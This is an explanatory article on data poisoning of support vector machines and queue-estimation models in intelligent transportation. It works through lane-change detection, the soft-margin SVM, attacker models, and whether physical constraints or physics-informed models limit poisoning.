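# Data poisoning of support vector machines in intelligent transportation, with lane-change detection as the main case

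## Lane-change detection, support vector machines and data poisoning

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change the model learned from it. Intelligent transportation systems (ITS) are the sensors, communication links and software that road operators and vehicle makers use to manage traffic and assist driving. Poisoning is a concern because much of the data these systems use comes from vehicles and phones that no operator controls. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a form of crowdsourcing in which travellers send data on their movements to a central server, and a malicious traveller, or someone who has hacked a traveller's device, can send false data. To illustrate the danger, the paper simulates an attack on a support vector machine (SVM), a classifier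 that separates two classes by the boundary with the widest margin. The SVM uses two numbers from a vehicle's trajectory to classify the vehicle as changing lanes or not.

A two-feature SVM is a modest target, but it appeals to researchers because training usually has a single exact solution, so they can calculate how far the boundary moves when a given record moves. That calculation is harder for a neural network, which may have many equally good solutions, and Wang and colleagues leave it to future work.

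### The lane-change task

An automated vehicle on a highway has to respond to cars in the next lane that may be about to cut in. De Cristofaro, Hofbaur and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Lane Change Intentions of Human Drivers*, point out that if the planning software notices a cut-in late, the result is sudden braking, lost time, discomfort and sometimes danger, so they put a predictor inside the planning module. The planner needs a reliable probability that a car will cut in, as well as a best guess about whether it will. Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti (2026), in *Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty*, warn that a badly calibrated probability affects how cautiously the vehicle drives.

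Strictly, detection means recognizing a lane change under way, and prediction means forecasting one before it happens. Researchers use the terms loosely. Wang and colleagues, for example, call their task lane-change detection but describe a classifier that predicts whether a vehicle will change lanes.

Lane-change detection starts with a vehicle's trajectory, a list of its positions at short, regular intervals, usually with the number of the lane it occupies. Wang and colleagues use part of the NGSIM US-101 dataset, an American collection that gives positions every 0.1 seconds. They compute two features from it. Lateral velocity is the change in the vehicle's sideways position between consecutive records, divided by 0.1 seconds. Space headway is the distance to the vehicle ahead in the same lane. Both features are intuitive signs of a lane change, since a car that drifts sideways is probably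 leaving its lane, and a car stuck close behind another has a reason to leave. Because the features have different units, metres per second and metres, they are then standardised to a common scale.

Dividing by 0.1 amplifies errors in position. An error of 5 centimetres in a single position changes the computed lateral speed by 0.5 m/s, which can be the entire difference in lateral speed between a car that stays in its lane and one that leaves it.

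Recent predictors use many more features. Kılınç and colleagues use the vehicle's own longitudinal and lateral speed and acceleration, along with the distance and relative speed of up to eight neighbouring vehicles and a flag for whether each neighbouring position is occupied. The extra features generally helped a boosted decision tree model, especially for predictions several seconds ahead, but a simpler Gaussian mixture model did better with only the four motion features.

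Each example's label, the class recorded for it, comes from the lane numbers. In the NGSIM experiment, the label is +1 if the Lane ID field changes and −1 if it does not. De Cristofaro and colleagues find the moment the lane number changes, when the centre of the vehicle crosses the line, and extract a stretch of trajectory that ends at a random moment up to a few seconds earlier. Kılınç and colleagues label every frame by whether a change follows within the next *h* seconds, for *h* from 1 to 6. The same frame can therefore count as lane keeping for *h* = 2 and as a lane change for *h* = 4. In *Multi-scenario highway lane-change intention prediction*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead use the sign of the lateral velocity to determine the direction of the change on ramps, where lane numbers do not run in order.

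So features and labels can both come from the recorded position. When a pipeline uses that position to work out the lane number, a false position changes the lateral speed, and it also changes the label if the error is large enough to cross a lane line.

These datasets also yield fewer usable examples than their size suggests. The highD dataset, which drones recorded over German highways, holds 147 hours of driving and more than 110,000 trajectories. De Cristofaro and colleagues selected the stretches before lane changes and matched them with an equal number of lane-keeping stretches, which left between 7,670 and 19,034 examples, depending on the settings. Fifty altered examples would equal about 0.05% of the number of trajectories but 0.65% of the smallest training pool.

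### From SVMs to transformers

SVMs were applied to lane-change detection as early as 2005, when Mandalia and Salvucci, in *Using support vector machines for lane-change detection*, trained them on data from an instrumented vehicle about the driver's behaviour and the surroundings. The benchmark was the "mind-tracking" system from Salvucci's *Inferring Driver Intent*, which simulated several possible driver intentions and picked the one whose simulated behaviour best matched the real driver's. That system reached 85% accuracy with 4% false alarms and detected 90% of lane changes within a second. Mandalia and Salvucci reported that SVMs outperformed the earlier algorithms and were especially good at early detection.

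Later researchers mostly kept the SVM and added a way to account for time. According to Kılınç and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues passed SVM outputs through a Bayesian filter to smooth them over time. Sharma and colleagues used an SVM to decide whether the driver meant to change lanes and a hidden Markov model to decide in which direction. Rákos, Aradi and Bécsi (2020) applied SVMs alongside Gaussian and neural-network classifiers in *Lane Change Prediction Using Gaussian Classification, Support Vector Classification*.

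Few people would now choose a plain SVM for the job. De Cristofaro and colleagues compared three kinds of neural network on highD and found that a transformer was best, with accuracy from 82.79% to 96.73% depending on how much input it had and how far ahead it predicted. Decision trees remain competitive. Shi and colleagues got 99.8% accuracy one second ahead on highD with LightGBM, a fast method for building many small trees, which beat their recurrent neural network. Their macro F1 score, which gives the rare lane changes the same weight as the common lane keeping, was 93.6%, so the accuracy figure somewhat overstates the model's performance. Kılınç and colleagues feed either boosted trees or a Gaussian mixture into a recursive Bayesian filter. *Decision Making and Ride Comfort Evaluation Based on Lane-Change Prediction* (2026) uses a predictor that turns twelve measurements into verbal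 categories, embeds them in a knowledge graph and applies Bayesian inference. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026) cites a predictor built on a large language model.

These scores shouldn't be used to rank the methods, because they come from different datasets, prediction horizons and mixtures of classes. In *Lane Change Intention Prediction of two distinct Populations using a Transformer*, De Cristofaro, Lex and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on highway data from Germany and Hong Kong. Accuracy was 85.44% when training and test data came from the same place and fell to 71.94% when they did not. An operator who wants accurate predictions on local roads therefore has a reason to keep collecting local data, and each new collection gives an attacker another chance to poison it.

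The same study still uses an SVM to find the line that divides the two directions of traffic. The researchers needed this line to measure sideways position on curved roads, but the datasets do not supply it. They fitted an SVM to the trajectory points on either side and used its boundary as the line, so all of the transformer's inputs depend on the SVM.

### The soft-margin SVM

Write *x* for the features of one vehicle and *y* for its label, +1 for a lane change and −1 for none. A linear SVM computes a score

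f(x) = w·x + b

where *w* is a list of weights, one per feature, and *b* is an offset. A positive score means "change" and a negative score "no change". The boundary is the set of points where the score is zero. With one feature it is a single value, with two features a line.

Many boundaries may separate the same training points. An SVM chooses among them by their margin, the band where the score f(x) is between −1 and +1. This band is 2/‖w‖ wide, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector, so smaller weights give a wider margin. If the two classes separate cleanly, the strictest version of the method finds the smallest ‖w‖ for which y·f(x) ≥ 1 at every training point, meaning that each point is on its own side and outside the band.

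Real data rarely separate cleanly. A driver may drift towards the line and come back. The soft-margin SVM therefore gives each training point *i* a slack ξᵢ, the amount by which it may fall short, and charges for it:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

At the optimum, each slack is as small as the constraints allow, so it equals the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ)). The loss is zero for a point on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin. It increases linearly once the point enters the margin, reaching 1 at the boundary and continuing to grow beyond it. The parameter *C* sets the penalty per unit of slack. A larger *C* reduces violations and fits the training data more closely, but it narrows the margin.

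The influence of single records shows best in the dual form of the problem. Attach a multiplier αᵢ ≥ 0 to the margin constraint of each point and ask where the combined expression is stationary. Varying *w* gives

w = Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

so the weight vector is a sum of training points, each counted with its own dual weight αᵢ. Varying *b* gives Σ αᵢ yᵢ = 0: the total weight on lane changes equals the total weight on lane keeping. Varying the slacks gives αᵢ ≤ C. What remains is to maximise Σ αᵢ − ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ yᵢ yⱼ (xᵢ·xⱼ) within those limits. The same *C* that prices errors therefore also caps the dual weight of any one training point.

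At the solution every point falls into one of three groups.

| Where the point lies | y·f(x) | Slack ξ | Dual weight α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the margin, on its own side | above 1 | 0 | 0 |
| On the margin's edge | exactly 1 | 0 | from 0 to C |
| Inside the margin or on the wrong side | below 1 | 1 − y·f(x) | C |

Points with zero dual weight drop out of the sum for *w*, so the same boundary would still be optimal if they were deleted and the model retrained. The remaining points, which lie on the edge of the margin, inside it or on the wrong side of the boundary, are the support vectors. This is central to poisoning because most of the training set may not affect the boundary, while a record on the wrong side carries the full weight *C* whether it is an accidental error or a planted one.

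The dual problem uses the features only through the products xᵢ·xⱼ. Replacing these products with a kernel, another measure of similarity, gives a curved boundary but keeps the same three groups of points and the same cap. The carriageway line in the Hong Kong study came from a kernel SVM, while the lane-change classifier of Wang and colleagues is linear.

### A one-feature example

This example uses invented numbers for four training records, with lateral speed as the only feature, left in metres per second to keep the arithmetic readable. Two vehicles with lateral speeds of 0.1 and 0.2 m/s kept their lane, and two at 0.8 and 1.0 m/s changed lanes.

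The closest pair from opposite classes is 0.2 and 0.8. The widest margin has its edges at those two values, so the boundary sits halfway, at 0.5 m/s. The score must be −1 at one edge and +1 at the other:

0.2w + b = −1

0.8w + b = +1

Subtracting gives 0.6w = 2, so w = 3.33 and b = −1.67. The margin is 2/3.33 = 0.6 m/s wide, as expected. The records at 0.1 and 1.0 score −1.33 and 1.67, which puts them outside the margin. They have zero dual weight, so removing them would leave the boundary at 0.5.

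The dual weights of the other two records must be equal, because the weights of the two classes have to balance. Solving w = α(0.8 − 0.2) gives α = 5.56. No dual weight may exceed *C*, so this solution requires a *C* of at least 5.56. If *C* is 5, both dual weights equal 5, *w* falls to 3, the margin widens to 0.67 m/s, and the two middle records have a total slack of 0.2. Any boundary from 0.47 to 0.53 m/s is then equally optimal, and the one returned depends on the software. If *C* is 10, for example, both weights stay below *C* and the clean boundary is 0.5 m/s.

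With this boundary, a lane-changing vehicle at 0.6 m/s would score 0.33, which is on the correct side but inside the margin, so its hinge loss would be 0.67. One at 0.4 m/s would score −0.33 and have a loss of 1.33.

The example resembles a rule that Kılınç and colleagues use as one of their baselines, which predicts a lane change whenever the lateral speed, in either direction, reaches a threshold. In both cases the training data determine a single speed threshold, but Kılınç and colleagues choose it for its balanced accuracy on those data, while an SVM would choose it for its margin.

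### What counts as data poisoning

In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes some of the training data. When someone then trains the support vector machine in the usual way, its decision boundary ends up in a different place, even though the finished software works correctly given the data it received.

Evasion alters the input to a trained model without affecting its training. Suppose a car drifts sideways at 0.8 m/s and a false report gives its sideways speed as 0.4 m/s. The SVM above scores the report −0.33 and classifies it as "no change". The result is wrong for that car at that moment, but the classifier is as good as before once the false reports stop. Poisoning, by contrast, shifts the boundary, so the classifier mislabels accurate reports from every vehicle that falls between the old boundary and the new one until someone retrains it on better data.

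A backdoor attack combines poisoning and evasion. The attacker plants training records that tie a pattern, the trigger, to a chosen class, and later presents the trigger to the trained model. In its taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies backdoors as poisoning and notes that no other attack in the literature needs control of both training and test data. A backdoor is hardly possible in a linear SVM that uses only lateral speed and headway, because its boundary is a straight line and cannot isolate a small pocket of inputs. A trigger would amount to pushing a vehicle across that line, which is evasion. Backdoors become possible with more features. NIST cites work by Severi and colleagues, who planted them in malware classifiers, including SVMs.

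Accidental label noise can look identical to poisoning in the data. While preparing the German and Hong Kong recordings, De Cristofaro and colleagues found and removed by hand seven examples, none of them planted, in which rapid lane changes or oscillation around the lane markings had disrupted the extraction of lane-change segments. Training treats accidental and planted wrong labels alike, but an attacker doesn't have to leave the errors to chance and can look for the few records whose alteration moves the boundary most.

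GPS spoofing means broadcasting counterfeit satellite signals to make a receiver compute a false position. It is a way to get false data into a system, and the type of attack depends on how the system uses that data. Spoofing can affect datasets in which vehicles or phones report their own positions, but not those like highD, which takes vehicle positions from drone video of highways. To poison highD, someone would have to tamper with the video, the processing or the files.

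### Goals, knowledge and budget

NIST classifies attacks by the stage of learning at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. The goals it lists for attacks on predictive models are availability breakdown, integrity violation and privacy compromise. Poisoning serves the first two. Availability poisoning degrades the model on nearly all inputs until it is useless. Targeted poisoning changes the predictions on a small number of chosen cases, and a variant targets a whole subpopulation, which in traffic might be trucks or vehicles on one ramp. Availability attacks usually show up in ordinary performance metrics such as precision and recall, as NIST observes, but an attack on a few cases may not.

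The attack of Wang and colleagues is instead model-targeted. The attacker first chooses a complete model, here a particular pair of weights, and then looks for data that will make training produce it. NIST's index has no entry for this kind of attack; its entry for "model poisoning" covers tampering with the model's parameters directly. Whether a model-targeted attack violates availability or integrity depends on the model chosen. For example, a boundary at 5 m/s would miss practically every lane change, while one at 0.6 m/s would miss only the gentle ones.

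For traffic data, it is useful to distinguish attackers by whether they control the labels. A label flip alters only the recorded class and needs little knowledge of the model, though NIST cautions that degrading the model as a whole may require altering a large percentage of records. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker can alter the features but not the labels. NIST considers this realistic where someone else does the labelling, and gives the example of malware files that anybody can submit and antivirus tools then classify. Trajectory data is often labelled by someone else too. A driver may report false positions, but the operator's software fills in the "lane change" field from the lane numbers. The attack of Wang and colleagues is a form of clean-label poisoning, since it shifts lateral speeds and headways and leaves the labels as they were.

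An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data, the features and the learning method, to black-box, where the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and may at most be able to query it. Gray-box attackers fall between the two. A common gray-box method is to build a substitute model, poison it, and hope the poisoned records also work on the real one. Wang and colleagues assume a white-box attacker. NIST calls such assumptions very strong but defends them as a way to test systems against the worst case. The assumption is fair for a model trained on a public dataset like NGSIM. If the model is trained on a company's private logs, the assumption gives the attacker more knowledge than they are likely to have, so the results are best read as an upper estimate of the harm.

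Finally, the perturbation budget limits how many records the attacker may change or add, and by how much. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) writes the poisoned training set as D′ = D ∪ Δ, where *D* is the clean data and Δ the injected, altered or mislabelled samples, with |Δ| ≤ ε. The attacker maximises the trained model's loss, either overall or on chosen inputs, while keeping D′ close enough to *D* to pass data-validation checks. This budget limits the number of records, whereas Wang and colleagues fix that number and limit the distance between the altered data *x* and the clean data x̄, so that ‖x − x̄‖ ≤ δ. Calling an attack "small" means little without saying which budget is meant, because a limit of ten records does not restrict how extreme those records are, and a limit on total distance allows one large change or tiny changes to thousands of records.

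In both versions, to evaluate any choice of altered data, the attacker has to work out the SVM that would result from training on it. This is a bilevel problem, with the choice of data at the upper level and the SVM's minimisation at the lower level. NIST lists it as a standard formulation of poisoning for SVMs.

### Two hard cases

Suppose someone spoofs a vehicle's position, and the live system acts on the false position and logs it. The spoofing is evasion at this point. If an engineer later trains a new model on those logs, the false record may also move the model's boundary. Under the definition, this is poisoning only if the spoofer wanted to corrupt the new model. If the spoofer only wanted to fool the live system, any damage to the new model is a by-product, closer to noise.

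NIST describes a case of deliberate poisoning in industrial plants. Operators there often retrain attack detectors on data from normal operation to keep up with gradual drift in the equipment. During retraining, an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors so that the detector accepts them as normal and misses the real attack later. The false signals enter through the live system, but the attacker's target is the retraining. The purpose of such signals hardly matters to the engineer on Friday, because the log doesn't record it and the boundary moves just as far either way. Any check on the training data therefore has to work whatever the purpose was.

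In the other case, training and use happen together. For example, a model could estimate the queue at a traffic light and be refitted at every signal cycle to the travel times of the cars that have just passed. Its training data and its live input are the same numbers. Evasion in the strict sense is impossible here because it requires a model that is already trained when the input arrives. False travel times change the fitted solution itself, which makes this poisoning. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks* treats learning in general as a mapping from data to the solution of an optimisation problem, and this mapping does not require the solution to stay in use for long. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2024), a survey by three of the same researchers, counts errors in both real-time decisions and offline learning among the results of poisoning.

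Poisoning a queue model differs from poisoning a lane-change classifier, even though the same term covers both. If the queue model starts afresh each signal cycle, an attack at 8:00 stops affecting it after the next clean cycle, whereas a lane-change classifier trained on bad logs may stay in service for months. However, nobody can review a signal cycle's data before the queue model uses it. Researchers have also built systems between these two cases, in which a lane-change SVM is updated with newly recorded lane changes while the vehicle is on the road. In these systems, a false record first affects the live prediction. If it then becomes a support vector, it continues to influence the decision boundary for as long as the update rule keeps it.

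## Why physical constraints do not keep poisoned data out

Whether a physical constraint protects a traffic model from poisoning depends on what it restricts. Traffic data have to obey physical limits: two cars cannot occupy the same stretch of lane, and a queue can only clear so fast after the light turns green. A model with such limits built in could resist poisoning if false records tend to break them. Wang and colleagues, who simulated the lane-change attack, mainly discuss a separate issue, which is that constraints make an attack harder to compute. The usual gradient methods can fail when the learning problem has inequality constraints, so Wang and colleagues propose a method that still works.

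### What a constraint can restrict

Some constraints limit the parameters a model may learn. For example, one way to estimate the queue at a traffic light is to fit a straight line to the vehicles' delays. The slope of the line reflects how fast the queue discharges. Traffic engineers know roughly which rates are possible, so they can require the slope *w* to satisfy ρ₁ ≤ w ≤ ρ₂. This limit applies during training, so the fitted slope stays in the range whatever the data.

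A car's lateral speed must also lie within a feasible range, a vehicle must keep a minimum headway behind the one in front, and vehicles in a single lane leave in the order they arrived. An operator could use these rules to reject records before training, but in the attack papers the attacker follows them to avoid notice.

The margin inequalities of an SVM are also constraints in the mathematical sense. Wang (2023), in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Transportation and Infrastructure-Enabled Defense Methods*, calls them "inherent constraints" and treats them separately from the practical limits on how vehicles move. They are not based on knowledge of traffic, and an SVM that filters spam has the same ones. They also cannot exclude a record, however absurd its lateral speed, because its slack can grow as large as needed to satisfy them.

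The only constraints in the lane-change classifier's learning problem are these margin inequalities. The physical bounds on lateral speed and headway apply to the attacker's altered records, not to the learned weights. Wang and colleagues motivate their method with physical constraints on learning, such as minimum and maximum green times in a queue model, but their lane-change experiment does not test whether such a constraint would help.

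An engineer could constrain the SVM's weights, for example by fixing the sign of each one. The clean model's weights were −7.64 for lateral velocity and −13.34 for headway, and the attacker wanted to make them equal. A model with both weights at −10 would have the same signs as the clean model, so it would satisfy the constraint. To rule out the attacker's target, the constraint would have to limit the ratio of the two weights, and physics does not determine how much headway should count relative to lateral velocity. Unlike a discharge rate, an SVM weight usually isn't a physical quantity with a known range.

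The limits on the data can also be loose. In *Data poisoning attacks on traffic state estimation and prediction*, an earlier study of two traffic models, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked an SVM that tells trucks from cars by how much their acceleration and deceleration vary. They set the bounds at each feature's smallest and largest values in the clean data. These bounds alone would let an altered record lie anywhere in the rectangle that the clean records span, including among vehicles of the other class, but a separate budget kept the changes small. Slight changes to six records made the two features equally important, although their weights had been −11.2 and −2.5 with clean data.

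Setting bounds this way requires clean data. If an operator computed the bounds from data that included poisoned records, a single extreme value could widen the permitted range.

### The exposure argument

The argument that traffic models are exposed to poisoning despite physical constraints has four premises:

1. People outside the organisation supply the training data or can alter them.
2. A physical constraint tests whether a record is plausible, which does not establish where it came from.
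3. Plausible records still leave enough room to move the model.
4. The model's output affects safety or traffic control.

If all four conditions hold for a system, an outsider can change how it handles traffic without sending a physically impossible record. The conditions hold better in some systems than in others.

Outsiders supply a lot of traffic data. Wang and colleagues give the example of Google, which collects movement data from Google Maps phone users who opt in to sharing. The survey *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems* describes many ways to get false data into such systems. One person can create many fake identities on a crowdsourced navigation service (a Sybil attack) and report a nonexistent traffic jam. On the wireless links between vehicles and roadside equipment, an attacker can alter messages, replay old ones or imitate a legitimate roadside unit.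 Detectors that recognise passing travellers by their Bluetooth or Wi-Fi signals are more vulnerable than traditional loop detectors. Data are also vulnerable in storage, after they have passed any checks at the point of collection.

Poisoned data can also enter through labelling, since whoever assigns the classes can assign wrong ones, although the survey found label flips to be relatively rare in transport research. Shared datasets are a less obvious entry point, because a team that trains on somebody else's trajectories depends on everyone who collected, cleaned, labelled and stored them. One altered copy could affect several models.

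The objection to this premise is that many training sets have no such contributors. A drone over a highway records vehicle positions without input from drivers, and a manufacturer may train only on logs from its own test vehicles. Links between vehicles and infrastructure may also be harder to attack. The survey found relatively few studies of attacks on them and suggests stronger security as a possible reason.

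The survey also counts attacks on live decisions as poisoning, and most of the attacks it reviews are of that kind, so it is weaker evidence about training data than its title suggests. Researchers have tested the attacks on vehicles mostly in simulation. All this is good evidence that outsiders can get false data into traffic systems, but much weaker evidence that the data end up in a training set, which happens only if someone saves them and trains on them later.

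Physical constraints can also be used to compare records with each other, which makes an attack harder but does not rule it out. If every car on a road reports its position, a false car has to fit between the real ones, and its reported movement has to stay consistent with theirs. But many systems collect data from only a sample of the traffic, which leaves gaps for a false report to fill, and an attacker who controls several identities can make their reports agree.

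An attacker can also fake consistency over time. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) considers a controller that engineers compute directly from recorded behaviour, without first building a model of the system. The attacker replaces the stored trajectory with a false but internally consistent one. The paper proves that such data can make the resulting controller destabilise the system. The result is about control in general, not traffic, but it shows that internal consistency is weak evidence that data is genuine. Comparing the data with a measurement that the attacker cannot alter is a stronger test, because at least that measurement has a known origin.

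Experiments are needed to find out how far an attacker can move the model using only plausible data. If the physical limits are tight and there are many honest records, the attacker may be able to move the model only by an amount nobody would notice. The truck classifier shows that loose limits can leave the attacker plenty of room. The queue experiment, described next, is a better test because it also limits what the model can learn.

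The premise about consequences is the easiest to overstate, because other safeguards often keep a model's wrong output from causing an accident. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems* argues that attacks on platoons, groups of vehicles that drive close together by exchanging data, would seldom cause crashes, because each vehicle has its own emergency braking. An automated car that fails to predict a cut-in can still brake when it detects the other car entering its lane, though later and harder. Engineers may also notice during testing that a retrained model has become worse and decide not to release it.

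Traffic signals are less protected, at least against delay. The survey cites work by Chen and colleagues in which false data from a single vehicle worsened traffic mobility by 23.4% at signals that rely on data from connected vehicles. That attack targeted the signal controller's live decisions, so it shows the effect of bad input but not how easily someone could poison a trained model.

### The attack on queue estimates

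In the queue experiment, Wang and colleagues used real travel times from a sample of vehicles at an intersection with traffic lights. Each record contains the time at which a vehicle crossed a line upstream of the intersection and the time it took to reach a second line downstream. The model works out the delay of each vehicle, divides the records into signal cycles and fits a line to each cycle by least squares:

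delay = b + w × arrival time

Vehicles that arrive earlier in the red phase wait longer, so the slope *w* is negative. The line reaches zero at its root, −b/w, the arrival time at which a vehicle would no longer have to queue. In the model, the queue length is proportional to this root.

The attacker tried to move the root as far as possible from its clean value. At each step, the algorithm found the vehicle whose record had the most influence, changed that record slightly in the most damaging direction and refitted the line. The altered vehicle had to stay at least the minimum headway from its neighbours at both lines, which also kept the vehicles in order. The slope had to stay within its bounds so that the queue never seemed to discharge unrealistically fast or slowly. As in the lane-change study, the attacker had full knowledge of the data and the model.

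The researchers compared this attack with random noise, which was ineffective, and with two gradient methods that ignored the bounds on the slope. The classical gradient method altered vehicles at random, while an improved version chose the most influential one. The new attack uses semi-derivatives, which are one-sided rates of change that take the constraints into account. It progressed faster than the classical method from early on and kept level with the improved method until the slope reached its upper bound, the flattest slope allowed.

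This happened at the 12th iteration according to Wang's dissertation and at the 13th according to the 2024 article. After that, the new attack slowed, but the error in the queue estimate kept growing. The gradient methods did worse and at times lost some of their earlier gains, the improved version around the 17th iteration and the classical one around the 21st.

### Why the bound slowed the attack without stopping it

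In an example with invented numbers, eight vehicles arrive five seconds apart, from 0 to 35 seconds. Their delays lie on a line with intercept 20 and slope −0.5, so the first vehicle waits 20 seconds and the last waits 2.5. The line's root, the arrival time at which the delay reaches zero, is 20/0.5 = 40 seconds.

If the slope has no bound, adding one second to the last vehicle's delay raises that end of the line, which flattens it and moves the root to about 41.0. Subtracting one second from the first vehicle's delay also flattens the line and moves the root to about 40.5. In the real experiment too, the most effective changes raised the delays at the tail of the queue and lowered those at its head, while vehicles in the middle had less influence.

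Suppose that −0.5 is the flattest slope allowed. If someone adds a second to the last vehicle's delay, the line cannot flatten, so the best fit moves straight up. With eight vehicles, the intercept rises by an eighth of a second and the root moves to 40.25, about a quarter of the effect without the bound. While the slope is fixed, the effect is the same whichever vehicle's delay is changed, because only the average delay matters.

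Subtracting a second from the first vehicle's delay now moves the line down and lowers the root to 39.75, the opposite of its earlier effect. A gradient method that ignores the bound can keep making this change as if the line could still tilt, which is why its results get worse.

| Change to one delay | Root with the slope free | Root with the slope held at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 40.0 |
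| Last vehicle, 1 second more | 41.0 | 40.25 |
| First vehicle, 1 second less | 40.5 | 39.75 |

The bound made the attack less efficient, but it limited only the slope, which represents how fast the queue clears. The attacker could still change the intercept by misreporting when the queue began to clear. If the intercept rises from 20 to 24 with the slope still at −0.5, the root moves from 40 to 48, and the estimated queue becomes 20% longer. In the example, this takes 4 seconds of false delay for each of the eight vehicles, or 32 seconds in total.

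Adding 4 seconds to every delay would also pass the tests of headway and order. Every vehicle would appear to cross the downstream line 4 seconds later, so the gaps between them would stay the same. But the false data would conflict with the signal controller's record of when the light turned green. A limit based on that record could catch this attack, provided the attacker cannot alter the record too.

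The bound may even remove a warning sign. Wang notes that an operator could easily detect an attack if the estimated model had the queue discharging too fast or too slowly. Once the fitting procedure enforces the permitted range, the operator never sees a slope outside it. A slope that sits exactly on its bound cycle after cycle would still be suspicious, but the operator would have to check for this pattern.

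Wang and colleagues simulated the effect of the false estimates on an intersection whose adaptive signals respond to estimated queue lengths. The attack raised total delay by 8% on average under medium demand and by 15% under high demand. It had no effect under low demand because no queue formed. This supports the premise about consequences for traffic control, but only for delay at one simulated intersection. For the truck classifier, the researchers expect effects on traffic management but did not measure any.

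### Do physics-informed models resist poisoning better?

A bound on one slope is a very simple use of physics. Physics-informed models build whole equations into the training of a neural network. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, explains that purely data-driven models can produce impossible results such as negative headways. A physics-informed model has to stay close to a classical model of how drivers follow each other, but it can still learn what the classical model misses. The survey reports that this works particularly well when data are scarce.

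In a common version, training minimises a sum of two terms:

total loss = error on the data + λ × violation of the physical equations

The number λ sets how heavily the second term penalizes violations of the physical equations. Unlike the bound on the queue's slope, this penalty lets the model violate the equations somewhat if that fits the data much better.

The queue experiment suggests that the physics term in such a model should resist false data that contradict the equations, but do little against false data that describe a possible state of traffic, such as a traffic jam that isn't there. A direct test would train a physics-informed traffic model and an unconstrained one on the same poisoned records and compare the damage. The closest experiments from 2025 and 2026 differ from this test in important ways, and their results are mixed.

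The study most relevant to traffic is Zhang's *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph-Based Traffic Forecasting* (2026), which considers an attacker able to manipulate a few road sensors. A common defence is adversarial training, in which the forecasting model is trained on manipulated readings. Zhang found that training on small, mathematically bounded changes did not transfer well to attacks that imitate genuine congestion, so knowing the physics of traffic helped the attacker.

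Zhang then gave the forecasting model the output of a physics-informed detector as an extra input. This combination did better than adversarial training in 13 of 15 pairings of model and dataset, even when the adversarial training had used the congestion-like attack itself. It lost almost no accuracy on clean data. Physical knowledge therefore helped the defender as a separate check on the readings. The attacks in this experiment sent false readings to a forecasting model, which is closer to evasion than to poisoning.

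Results from power grids are similarly encouraging. In *Learning Without Adversarial Training*, Falas, Asprou and colleagues (2026) trained a physics-informed network to estimate the state of a grid, then tested it on a kind of false measurement absent from its training data. The network was more robust when it learned from clean data how to balance the physics against the measurements. This robustness therefore depends on how much weight λ gives the physics, and a badly chosen λ could remove it. All the training data were clean, so the study does not test what happens when an attacker poisons the data used to learn that balance.

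*naPINN* (2026) does fit its model to corrupted measurements, but it estimates how reliable each one is and gives the doubtful ones less weight. Under severe corruption, it consistently outperformed other physics-informed methods designed for bad data. Since those methods also used physical constraints, the improvement must have come largely from the weighting. The corruption consisted of artificial noise and gross outliers in simulated benchmarks. A careful attacker would avoid gross outliers, so the weighting might miss subtler poisoned data.

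*Security Defense of Transportation Networks Against Cyberattacks*, the final report of a study that ran from April 2024 to March 2026, develops a physics-guided neural network to detect abnormal lane changes during a cyberattack. The attacks it considers manipulate what an automated vehicle perceives about surrounding traffic, or the messages it receives. This defence also works during live operation, which is a different task from keeping a classifier's training records clean.

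There is also evidence that knowledge of physics can help an attacker poison a traffic model. *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems* describes a backdoor attack on a neural network that controls an automated vehicle's speed. The attack's triggers are patterns of acceleration and braking by surrounding vehicles, designed using established principles of traffic physics. One trigger made the vehicle cause stop-and-go waves, and another made it accelerate into the car in front. A filter that rejects only physically impossible movements would not reject these patterns.

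Finally, the equations themselves can be wrong. *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks trained to satisfy equations in which someone has corrupted a coefficient. Such a network can satisfy the wrong equations very well, so a small violation term does not prove that its answers are correct. Letting the network estimate the coefficient from the data during training did not solve the problem in the paper's experiments, because the rest of the network absorbed the information that should have corrected the coefficient.

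The experiments in that paper are not about traffic, but traffic models also have coefficients, such as the range of discharge rates in the queue model. If an operator estimates that range from past travel times, an attacker who can alter those records may be able to widen the range before attacking the queue estimates.

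## How a few training points can move the margin

A training point's influence on an SVM is the change in the trained classifier when someone moves, relabels, removes or adds that point and retrains the SVM. The one-feature example shows how much influence can differ between points. Its clean lane-keeping records are at 0.1 and 0.2 m/s, its clean lane-change records are at 0.8 and 1.0 m/s, and the boundary is at 0.5 m/s, halfway between 0.2 and 0.8.

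Suppose an attacker changes the record at 0.8 to 0.4 and leaves its label as "change". If *C*, the penalty on training errors, is high enough, the closest pair with opposite labels is now 0.2 and 0.4, and the boundary drops to 0.3. The classifier then labels every car that drifts sideways at between 0.3 and 0.5 m/s as changing lanes. If the attacker instead changes the record at 1.0 to 0.9, the boundary stays at 0.5, because that record lies outside the margin and has zero dual weight in both positions.

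### What C limits and what it doesn't

The boundary reaches 0.3 only if *C* is at least 50. A gap of 0.2 between the classes requires w = 2/0.2 = 10, and since w = α(0.4 − 0.2), each of the two records needs a dual weight of 50. If *C* is 10, neither weight can exceed 10, and the optimal solution treats the altered record as an error. The records at 0.1 and 1.0 then lie on the margin's edges, with the boundary halfway between them at 0.55. The attack has therefore raised the boundary, although the attacker wanted to lower it.

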